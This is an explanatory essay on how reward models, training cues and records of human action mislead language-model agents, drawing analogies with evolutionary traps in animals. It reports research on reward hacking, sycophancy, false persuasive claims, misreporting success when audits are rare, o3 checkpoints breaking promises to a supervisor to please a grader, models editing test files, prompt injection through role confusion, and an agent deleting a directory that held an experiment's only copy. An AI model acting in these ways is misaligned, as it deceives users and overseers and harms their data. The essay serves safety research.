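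Two reward models from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, gave very different rankings. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

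Both reward models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. If so, the reward models learned to treat the mention of a group as a sign of a bad answer.

All ten reward models also gave higher scores to common English words when the question asked for the "best" thing, and seven did when it asked for the "worst". But common words also tend to be more positive. After a correction for that, the effect remained significant in only two models for "best", though in eight for "worst". One-word answers are also unlike the answers these judges normally score. The rankings show what a judge responds to where its training gave little guidance, but they don't measure how often real answers benefit from these preferences.

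Some of the disagreement comes from the language model a reward model is built on. Developers usually make a reward model by adjusting an existing language model to predict preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively highly, while Gemma-based ones did so for words about relationships, such as "friends". The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained language models assigned to these words, before any preference training. Researchers can test the original language model directly for a bias, whereas Mizuno and Soma had to infer an ancestor's bias from its living descendants.

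The team also trained its own reward models from both starting points on identical preference data. Between two of these models, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Closing it seemed to take at least about 100,000 preference pairs. Even that many didn't close the gap between reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen and the other two kinds. Two reward models that another group trained by a different method, on more than 630,000 pairs, still differed strikingly.

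An agent trained against a judge that inherited a bias from its underlying language model should learn that bias too. If a Gemma-based judge gives higher scores to warm, sociable language, the agent may use that language in an incident report, where nobody wants it. The agent would keep doing so after release, when no judge is rewarding it. A second judge built on the same language model might share the bias and fail to detect the problem.

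### Answers optimised against a reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for flaws by training a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. They attacked three leading reward models, one from Skywork and two from Nvidia, and found a different weakness in each. People then compared the attacking answers with ordinary ones that the reward model had ranked lower:

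| Reward model | What earned a high score | Pairs in which people preferred the ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Repeating the user's prompt | 100% |
| Nvidia, 70 billion parameters | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% |
| Nvidia, 340 billion parameters | Leaving out punctuation | 79% |

The percentages are approximate because they come from about 50 pairs for each reward model. Attacks that worked on one of Nvidia's reward models did not work on the other, and the team found only weak transfer involving Skywork's.

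A different judge should therefore catch most exploits of this kind. If an agent learned to pad its reports with text that one reward model scored highly, it would lose the advantage when another graded them. But disagreement between judges helps detect only severe cases. In a test with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models barely correlated with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05) but correlated strongly with the quality of adversarial answers (−0.70). Disagreement also wouldn't reveal answers that exploit a flaw both judges share.

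Retraining can also make the judge harder to exploit. The team added about 1,000 attacking answers to the training data as examples of bad answers and trained the reward model again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the new judge stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as before. The repair tripled the computation required, and adding many more attacking answers made results worse. The score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models that uses ordinary answers, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, which barely reflected how much harder the judge had become to exploit.

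In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for gibberish that would score highly on a Llama-based reward model from Skywork, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. GPT-5's answers to 100 questions scored 17.5 on average, while gibberish from two versions of the search averaged 33.6 and 43.8. In the more successful version, all 800 outputs outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question. Random gibberish averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answers, so the reward model did not simply give high scores to anything unfamiliar.

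These outputs resemble the arbitrary flaws discussed earlier more than supernormal stimuli, because their scores did not rise steadily with the amount of gibberish. In one version of the attack, outputs cut off at 1,792 tokens scored about 7, far below GPT-5's answers. Another 256 tokens raised the score above 30.

Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce such text, because it penalizes drifting from the original model, a penalty Zhang and colleagues had switched off. In the formula above with β = 1, a lead of 26 points multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 2 × 10^11, but ten tokens that each have a probability of one in 10,000 have a combined probability of 10^−40. The penalty doesn't protect against flattery in this way, because the original model already produces it easily. The exploits most likely to remain in a released model are therefore ones that look like good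 answers.

### Flattering the user

Human judges have biases too, and one result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

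The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, in an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. It also wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is OpenAI's own account. The update included several changes, and no published experiment separates the effect of the buttons from the rest.

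The explanation is plausible because people usually press such a button before they have acted on the advice. Their rating reflects how the answer feels but misses most of its consequences, and they might judge the same answer differently a month later.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of OpenAI's testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company released it because trials with users had gone well. Those trials could not have revealed the problem if the users in them liked flattery for the same reasons as the users who pressed the feedback buttons, whereas the testers were a different judge and did notice something.

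An agent with this disposition would probably accept a flawed plan from its user, carry it out and describe the result too favourably. In a chat, the user can still ignore a flattering answer. Once an agent has carried out the plan on a bank's payment system or a customer's server, its agreement with the user does nothing to correct the flaws. If the agent works unobserved, it gains nothing from flattery, but it may still be deferential because training strengthened both tendencies together.

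### Winning over a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models learn from an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each chose between two messages.

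Training made the message that most of the audience preferred more likely. In the version reported here, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then matched each trained model against its original on new products, candidates and articles. GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material for false or misleading claims:

| Task | Model | Trained version's win rate | False or misleading before training | After training |
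|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

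The audience saw only the two messages, not the source, so no one in this environment could penalise an invented detail. This fits sensory exploitation well, because naming a specific material or raising the death toll makes a message more vivid, and the audience responds as it would to a true detail.

It is less clear whether the false claims won the votes. Qwen's sales pitches became misleading more often but won almost no extra sales, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The largest relative increase, 189%, was from a base of only 1.7%. Training a model on its own messages might also make it invent more claims, regardless of which messages the audience chose. Comparing it with a copy trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the rise depends on the audience's choices.

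El and Zou tested the sales pitches on people, who chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its rate with the simulated audience. The persuasive effect therefore extended from an AI model imitating people to real people, whereas tricks that exploit reward-model flaws, such as omitting punctuation, worked on one judge and failed with others.

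Replacing one persuadable judge with another may not help. An agent that makes false claims in sales pitches will probably go undetected and keep making them unless someone compares the claims with the product.

### Reports that nobody audits

Agents often report on their own work, and a user who reads only the report is in the same position as El and Zou's audience. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct. When audits were rare, the models learned to claim success even when their answers were wrong.

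The incentive is simple to calculate. Suppose an unchallenged claim of success earns 1 point, an admission of failure earns nothing, and an audit that exposes a false claim costs c points. With a probability q of an audit, a false claim has an expected value of

(1 − q) − qc,

which is positive whenever q is less than 1/(1 + c). If exposure costs 4 points, false claims pay unless audits catch at least one in five.

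Auditing agents more often after release would expose their habit of misreporting work but would not remove it, because they learned it from how often they were audited in training and their weights are now fixed. The IBM team also found that learned exploits could transfer to new tasks, and that a "student" model trained on a cheating model's outputs cheated more. An agent could therefore misreport kinds of work it was never trained on, and models trained on its outputs might do the same.

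### Learning what the judge wants

Training could give a model fixed habits that happen to please the judge, such as flattery or confident reports, or it could teach the model to work out what the judge wants and do that. A male guppy's red spots are a fixed signal that requires no representation of what females like. A language model may be more flexible because its corpus describes graders and how they score. The two possibilities look alike during training. Under a new judge, a model with fixed habits would keep them, while one that tracks the judge would change its behaviour as its beliefs about the judge changed.

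Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for the second possibility. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded double quotation marks in Python code, while users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The choice makes no difference to how a program runs. If R is the rate at which a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

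R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double).

A positive result means the model follows the grader's preferences when they conflict with users' preferences. The documents have to describe such a conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

The team applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, none of which had safety training. Across 14 coding tests and three matters of style, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the gap changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to all invented documents.

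The clearest result concerned honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
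|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern. Without any documents, the late checkpoint also broke the promise about 87% of the time, so by default it behaved much as it did when it believed only finishing mattered.

Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two open models that passed coding tasks by editing the test files. When the models chose between two ways of building lists in code, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that trick. One proposed reason is that tracking the grader earns reward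 in many training environments, while any single trick earns it in only a few.

The rise across checkpoints was observed in a single training run, and it was smaller and less certain in two of the four main coding tests. Most tasks were short, and the released o3 had further training. Højmark and colleagues could not rule out every side effect of the invented documents, but flaws in the documents alone would not explain why their effect grew between checkpoints.

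If agents adapt their behaviour to whatever is judging them, a new judge can change that behaviour without any change to their weights. An agent that keeps its promises while it believes a grader rewards honesty may break them when it works for a company whose monitoring software counts only completed tasks. An agent with fixed habits would behave the same way in both settings, but if agents adapt to the judge, a good record under one judge is weak evidence about behaviour under another.

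The prediction is less definite when there is no judge. Højmark and colleagues argue that nothing would then tie the agent's behaviour to its developers' intentions, because the approval it had been tracking would no longer exist. But an agent may not know that nobody is checking. If it assumes the usual grader is present, it should keep doing whatever that grader rewarded, and its users couldn't distinguish this from a habit.

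## Cues that were reliable in training and fail in use

A judge that treats confidence as a sign of quality can reward bad answers. Language models also rely on cues, and a cue that was accurate throughout training may become inaccurate in use. The model can then fail even if its judge made no mistakes and nobody exaggerated its inputs.

### How evolutionary traps form

Animals use cues to choose mates, find food and navigate. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, traced evolutionary traps to sudden human changes to an environment, which can break the link between a cue and the outcome it used to predict. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, reach the water by crawling towards the moonlight over it. Lamps near a beach are brighter, so the hatchlings crawl inland instead, where they face predators and exhaustion.

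To call something an evolutionary trap, Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, require evidence that animals choose an option at least as readily as the alternatives, and that those choosing it survive or reproduce less well. An animal that takes a bad option because nothing better is available is not in a trap. Male jewel beetles in Australia met both conditions. They courted brown beer bottles, whose colour and bumpy base resembled a group of females, and ignored fertile females nearby. The trap disappeared when the manufacturer removed the bumps.

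Seabirds that eat plastic are a less certain case. *Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical for olfactory foraging seabirds* (Savoca et al., 2016) proposes that the birds find it by smell. Algae release dimethyl sulphide when krill eat them, and some seabirds follow this scent to the krill. Plastic beads that the researchers left in the sea off California for about three weeks gave off the same compound, because algae coat floating plastic. According to UC Davis' *Why Do Seabirds Eat Plastic?*, species that track the scent are nearly six times as likely to eat plastic as species that do not.

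Dell'Ariccia, Phillips and colleagues (2017), in *Comment on "Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical"*, called the idea appealing but argued that questionable data had led Savoca's team to misclassify some species. Avery-Gomm, Potapova and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency of plastic occurrence varies across phylogeny but not ecology in seabirds*, compiled a larger data set of 93,281 birds and found plastic in 182 of 240 species. Neither diet nor foraging method had a consistent effect, and the best predictor was how closely species were related. Petrels and their relatives contained plastic more often than penguins (48% compared with 5%). But related species tend to share a sense of smell, gut anatomy and many other traits, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the cue. Some birds also swallow plastic inside their prey, which doesn't require any preference for plastic.

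An animal can also get into trouble by failing to respond. Cooper and colleagues (2014), in *Island tameness*, compared how close a threat could come to lizards of 66 species before they fled, and found that island species let it come closer. *From tameness to wariness* explains that animals lose their defences where these do more harm than good, since a lizard that keeps running away has less time to feed. On an island without predators, lizards could safely ignore an approaching animal, but they kept doing so after people introduced predators. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* cites an estimate that 95% of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 have happened on islands, in large part because of this vulnerability. The paper itself studies an exception, an island population of rattlesnakes that became more defensive.

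The turtle and the lizard need different remedies. The turtle detects light well but responds to it in the wrong way. The lizard fails to make a distinction that its surroundings never rewarded, as do the models in Dalla Riva's theory that merge two states of the world.

### What makes a trap severe

Robertson and Blumstein call a trap "severe" if animals prefer the bad option, and an "equal-preference" trap if they choose it as often as a better one. The cost of a wrong choice matters as well. National Geographic (2013), reporting on a paper by Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih, notes that some traps kill animals while others only waste their time. A simple way to combine these factors is to write the average loss per decision as

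loss = e × p × c,

where e is how often the bad option is on offer, p is the probability of choosing it, and c is how much worse it is than the best alternative. With two options, p is 0.5 in an equal-preference trap and higher in a severe one, so a stronger preference can at most double the loss. The cost has no such limit. A model that misreads a cue equally often in chat and as an agent has the same p in both settings, but c can be far larger for the agent.

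Data on plastic ingestion illustrate why it matters how harmful an error is, as well as how often it occurs. *A quantitative risk assessment framework for mortality due to macroplastic ingestion* (Murphy, Baechler and colleagues, 2025) used data from more than 10,000 necropsies. Among seabirds, 35% had eaten plastic and 1.6% had died of it. Among sea turtles, the figures were 47% and 4.4%. The proportion that had eaten plastic was only about a third higher in turtles than in seabirds, but the proportion killed by it was almost three times as high. These are proportions of dead animals, so they don't give the risk for living ones.

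### The coin at the end of the level

A simple example from machine learning is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and lava to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

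The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation, in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. The report contrasts it with goal misspecification, in which developers supply a goal that is an imperfect proxy. The exploited judges of the previous section are mostly cases of misspecification. In CoinRun the reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by touching the coin.

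Training could not separate the two goals because they never disagreed. In every training level, an agent reached the coin if and only if it reached the end, so any sequence of moves earned the same reward under either goal. More training on the same levels would not have helped. Now suppose that a share ε of levels have the coin in a random place, and that an agent running for the end picks up such a coin by accident with probability q. If both kinds of agent always survive, a coin-seeker averages a reward of 1 and an end-runner averages

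1 − ε(1 − q).

When ε is 0, the two rewards are equal. If ε is 0.1 and q is 0.55, the end-runner's average reward is 0.955, and training can act on the small difference between the two rewards.

That value of q is realistic. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the displaced coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. When the trained agent missed the coin, it carried on past it to the right. Its small advantage may come entirely from avoiding hazards rather than from seeking the coin. To diagnose a misgeneralised goal, researchers therefore need to measure progress towards the suspected wrong goal as well as the right one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this and finds that agents that fail at the true goal can still pursue the proxy competently.

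Langosco and colleagues found that agents misgeneralised less often when a larger share of their training coins was placed randomly. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original result and then spread the training coins evenly over the last 20% of each level. The resulting agent could collect coins anywhere in a level, including the first 80%, where it had never seen one in training. Training had to include enough cases in which running to the end was wrong, but it did not have to cover every position the agent would meet.

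Biologists face the same ambiguity when they predict how animals will respond to change. Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid environmental change in games*, analysed contests over a resource worth V, in which two aggressive animals that meet risk losing C in a fight. With V at 1 and C at 2, the stable outcome is for animals to be aggressive half the time. Half the animals may always be aggressive, every animal may be aggressive at random half the time, or each may adjust its aggression to the value of the resource. All three populations average a payoff of 0.25 per encounter. If the resource then loses half its value, the always-aggressive animals lose an average of 0.125 per encounter, those that act at random average zero, and those that adjust average about 0.19. Biologists could not have predicted which population would do best after the change from how often the animals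 fought before it.

### Always choosing option A

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reproduced the CoinRun problem in language models. The researchers turned 1,266 mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train small and medium-sized open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google on them. Some copies were trained with the correct answer in shuffled positions, and others with it always at option A. As in CoinRun, every reward was correct. They then tested all the copies on 135 new problems with shuffled answers.

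Many models trained with the correct answer at A learned to choose A. Copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained this way chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the test right, about the same as guessing, while copies trained on shuffled answers got about 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B got 31% right when trained with the answer at A and 82% when trained on shuffled answers. The larger Qwen models kept their accuracy even when trained with the answer at A.

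The training method may partly explain the difference. Reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the average, so a model that solves a problem every time gains nothing from the shortcut, while a model that often guesses wrong gains whenever it happens to pick A. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B was also good at the problems. But in the first stage of training, the models gave only a letter, without reasoning, so even a capable model may have had to guess and learned the shortcut before it could use its ability.

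Some models could still solve the problems, just as the CoinRun agents could still dodge monsters. They worked out the right number and then chose A, which was a different number. An AI judge found this mismatch in 66% of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B. A mechanical check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, found it in 19%, so its true frequency is uncertain. Each figure is far higher than the same method found after shuffled training.

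The habit also spread beyond mathematics. On 50 questions in subjects such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after shuffled training. In a single moral dilemma, it chose a harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was A, and never when the researchers moved the same text to B. The model was following the option's position, which was irrelevant to the dilemma, rather than showing a preference for harm.

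### Who is speaking

Developers can easily shuffle the answers to a quiz, but they are less likely to notice that in almost all of their conversational data, the label on a piece of text correlates with how the text is written.

A model receives a conversation as one stream of tokens. Labels in the stream mark each stretch as the developer's standing instructions (the system role), the user's words, the model's own reasoning, its answer, or output from a tool such as a web browser. These roles carry different authority, so the model should act on a request from the user but treat the same sentence in a web page only as information. In training, user text usually sounds like a person asking for something, and reasoning text sounds like someone working through a problem. A model could therefore reach much the same training loss whether it learns to recognise a role by its label, its style or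 both.

Agents encounter text whose style doesn't match its label. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize some emails, and in one of them a manager tells a colleague to delete last year's files. The label correctly marks the email as tool output, but the manager's sentence sounds like a user's request. An agent that relies on style might delete the files.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured which cue models represent. Their instrument is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a token at some layer of the network. For each token t, the probe estimates

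P(role | h_t),

where h_t is the hidden state. Training such a probe on ordinary conversations would not work, because the probe could learn the style of each role and ignore the labels. It would have the same problem as the CoinRun agent.

The team instead took passages of ordinary web text, made five copies of each, and put a different role label around each copy. The words were identical, so the probes could distinguish the copies only by the label's effect on the hidden states. The team trained the probes on 1,250 passages per model and then applied them to conversations not used in that training.

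The first was a short exchange about gardening, processed by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to "the model's own reasoning" for text written in the style of reasoning:

| Labels on the conversation | Probability of "own reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| Everything labelled as user text | 85% |

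With correct labels, the user's words and the model's answers scored only 3% and 5%, so the probe was not giving everything a high score. Reasoning-style text labelled "user" scored just 2% as user text, so style had a stronger effect than the label when the two conflicted. The team had trained the probe to detect labels, yet it responded to style, which means that the two cues move the hidden state in the same direction.

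To go beyond a single conversation, Ye and colleagues ran a related test on four models with 200 real conversations. They labelled user-written text as tool output, but the probes still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. Position is also a cue. System instructions normally come first, and the probes gave text a lower probability of being system text the later it appeared, whatever its label.

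The labels still affect the models' hidden states. On plain web text, where style gives little evidence of a role, the effect is large enough for a probe to learn from. Parts of the hidden state that these probes don't read might also contain information about the label. However, Ye and colleagues found that the probes' readings predicted what the models went on to do, so the confusion affects behaviour as well as the internal representation. They tested models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

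One likely reason models rely so heavily on style to identify a speaker is that they learn to use it before they see special labels. During pretraining, a model learns to tell speakers apart in plays, interviews and forum threads, usually without such labels. Post-training adds the labels, but the model can already tell who is speaking by other means, so they do little to reduce its loss. A label also appears only once, at the start of a passage, whereas nearly every phrase carries some evidence of style.

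This is a security risk because outsiders can imitate a style even when they can't change a label. A model that relies on style may therefore give untrusted text the same authority as text from its user.

### Breaking the correlation or teaching known cases

Robertson and Blumstein suggest that conservationists deal with a trap by making the bad option less attractive or less harmful, limiting access to it, or improving the alternatives. Florida made lights near beaches less attractive to turtles by replacing some with long-wavelength lamps that the animals cannot see and pointing others downwards. Counts of green turtle nests rose a hundredfold, although other conservation measures contributed. Companies that deploy agents can similarly limit which documents an agent reads, or reduce the harm from mistakes by requiring a person to approve irreversible actions, but neither measure changes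 the agent's disposition.

Changing an animal's response usually means teaching it about a particular danger. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* (Greggor, Clayton and colleagues, 2014) describes work with northern quolls, Australian predators that die from attacking poisonous cane toads. Researchers fed quolls small dead toads coated with a chemical that causes nausea. After release, the trained quolls avoided live toads and survived. The training works because cane toads look much alike, but it gives quolls no reason to avoid another poisonous species that arrives later.

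Developers can do the equivalent by training a model on known examples of text that it mistook for a user's request. Unlike conservationists, they can also change the conditions that produced the response. Five roles and five matching styles make 25 combinations of label and style, and ordinary training data come almost entirely from the five in which label and style match. Developers could add examples from the other 20 and reward the model for responding according to the label.

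The trap account predicts different results for these two remedies. Training on known cases should reduce errors on similar text, but the model would keep relying on style, so unfamiliar wording should still mislead it. Training on mixed combinations should make style a poor guide during training, and the improvement should extend to styles the model has never seen with the wrong label. The coin experiment by Shah and colleagues supports the second prediction, since agents trained on a limited range of coin positions handled every position.

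For roles, the evidence so far concerns only the first remedy. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist misleading text mainly by recognising familiar patterns, and cite models that failed on new cases despite near-perfect scores on standard tests. They add that a model trained to resist a certain kind of request will also be less likely to follow it when it comes from the real user. A model that went by the label would largely avoid this false-alarm problem.

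For a direct comparison, researchers could train one copy of a model on known cases and another on an equal number of mixed combinations, then test both on styles that neither had seen under the wrong label. They could also use the role probes to check whether the second copy's hidden states had begun to follow the label. If both copies did equally well on the new styles, the trap account's prediction would be wrong.

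Mishra and colleagues trained the models that had learned to choose A for another 200 steps with shuffled answers. Some recovered almost completely on mathematics, but two of the three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects. Breaking a correlation before a model has learned to depend on it may work better than breaking it afterwards, although 200 steps is a short period of training.

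Mixing labels and styles would also leave other cues in place. Ye and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which models trained to separate roles learned to rely on position instead. If system text always comes first, a model can identify it without using the label or the style. Developers would therefore have to vary position and any other feature that consistently accompanies a role, but they can only vary the features they have thought of. Conservationists have the same difficulty with fish that eat tiny pieces of plastic. *Can Fish Escape the Evolutionary Trap Induced by Microplastics?* notes that researchers have often counted the pieces but have seldom studied which cues make a fish swallow them.

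## Why learning from records of action is poor preparation for acting

People usually act on something they have seen or already know, so their actions are evidence of what they knew. This cue is much harder to vary than position or style, because almost every record of human action contains it. Someone who deletes a folder has probably checked that nobody needs it, but the log shows only the deletion. A language model that learns from such logs can produce the same command without having checked anything.

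### A trader who always expects a profit

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses the resulting error, which it calls an auto-suggestive delusion. The model treats an action it has just generated as evidence of an observation that nobody made. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) explains this error with the example of a stock trader.

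An expert trader can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, and the two are equally likely. She buys before a rise and sells before a fall, so she profits every time. A model learns from records of her trades and their results, but the records don't include what she knew. The model therefore predicts, correctly, that she will profit whether she buys or sells.

Now the model trades in her place, choosing whatever she would be likely to do next. It buys half the time and sells half the time, and since it can't tell which way the price will move, half of its trades lose money. But after each trade it still predicts a profit with certainty, because every trade in the data was followed by a profit.

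The mistake is to condition on an action instead of intervening with it. To condition on an action is to learn that it happened and revise one's beliefs about everything connected with it, including its causes. To intervene is to set the action oneself, which can affect what comes later but is no evidence about what came before. Statisticians write an intervention as do(a). For the trader,

P(profit | buy) = 1, but P(profit | do(buy)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

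More generally, let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o its result. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The two calculations differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that someone who knew θ would choose a. This factor should be included when an expert chose the action, but not when the model did.

Ortega and colleagues show how the extra factor affects an agent that plays five slot machines. One machine pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert in the data knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts by playing machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. A model that also treats its own choice as evidence raises it to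 33% instead, so it becomes more confident in the machine after losing.

In one sample run, such an agent played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. It settled on a wrong machine in two of its three sample runs, while an agent that treated its actions as interventions moved towards the right one in all three of its runs. These six runs only illustrate the calculation, which doesn't depend on them.

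Douglas and colleagues give an example from ordinary text. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell", and the text now names Maxwell as the author. In the training data, people who write such a sentence have usually looked up the author, so the model continues as if its guess were correct.

An agent can do more damage this way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, yet the evaluation scored the task as solved. Nobody has shown that a delusion caused this, and the agent may just have been careless. But clearing a large directory is mostly safe in human records, because the people who did it knew what the directory contained.

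Brains seem to avoid this confusion. The motor system sends a copy of each command to the sensory system, which can then discount the effects of the body's own movements. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people can't tickle themselves. Role labels could help a language model in the same way by marking which text it wrote, but Ye and colleagues found that models often rely on style instead.

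The delusion matters little when other evidence reveals the hidden fact. If the records had included a reliable price forecast, the model could have read it and traded as well as the expert. Conditioning and intervening would then have given the same prediction.

### Playing as if someone else will finish the game

A model can also be wrong about its own future moves. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and demonstrate it with a card game. In each of three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next. Any other sequence loses the game.

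Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and is then asked to produce a game that ends in a win. Random players who open with a diamond go on to win a quarter of the time, because they still need two more diamonds. Those who open with a heart win half the time. The share of winners who opened with a diamond is therefore

P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓.

The model opens with a heart in two games out of three. If it opened with a diamond, it would play two more diamonds and win for certain, because every winner in the data who opened with a diamond did so. But it chooses its first card as if a typical player from the data were going to choose the rest, so it wins two thirds of its games, when it would win all of them by always opening with a diamond.

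The bias grows with the length of the plan. In a ten-round version where the only sure way to win is to play ten diamonds, random players who open with a diamond win one game in 512. The model would open with a diamond in one game out of 257, though it would win every game it opened that way. A coding agent with this flaw would tend to add a feature with a quick patch that works passably whoever continues the job, rather than reorganise the program first.

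More data of the same kind doesn't correct either error. Another million random games would only bring the model's estimate closer to one third, and another million of the expert's trades would strengthen its prediction that purchases end in profit. Both predictions are true of the people in the data, so a larger model will make them more accurately. Ortega and colleagues note that even a data set with every possible sequence of events would not be enough, because the hidden facts would still affect how often each sequence appeared. They also warn that training on a later corpus that contains a model's own text will confirm the model's delusions.

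### Retraining on the model's own actions

A model needs data on its own actions and their results. After the trading model has bought and sold blindly a thousand times, its records show that about half the trades lost money. Once retrained on them, it will correctly estimate the chance of a profit at about half, but it still won't be able to predict which way the price will move.

Ortega and colleagues propose another method, "counterfactual teaching". After the model acts, an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what she would have done, and training makes the model more likely to choose that. This can improve the model's choices as well as its expectations, but it requires an expert during training. When they wrote, doing the same with recorded demonstrations alone was an open problem.

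The remedy in the card game is to let the model play, train it on the games it wins, and repeat. After the first round of learning, an opening diamond always leads to a win and an opening heart leads to one half the time. Each further round therefore doubles the odds of a diamond, raising its probability from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9.

Douglas and colleagues prove that this procedure converges on an optimal strategy in any finite game that ends in a win or a loss. For a game with one move, the probability of choosing a after k rounds is

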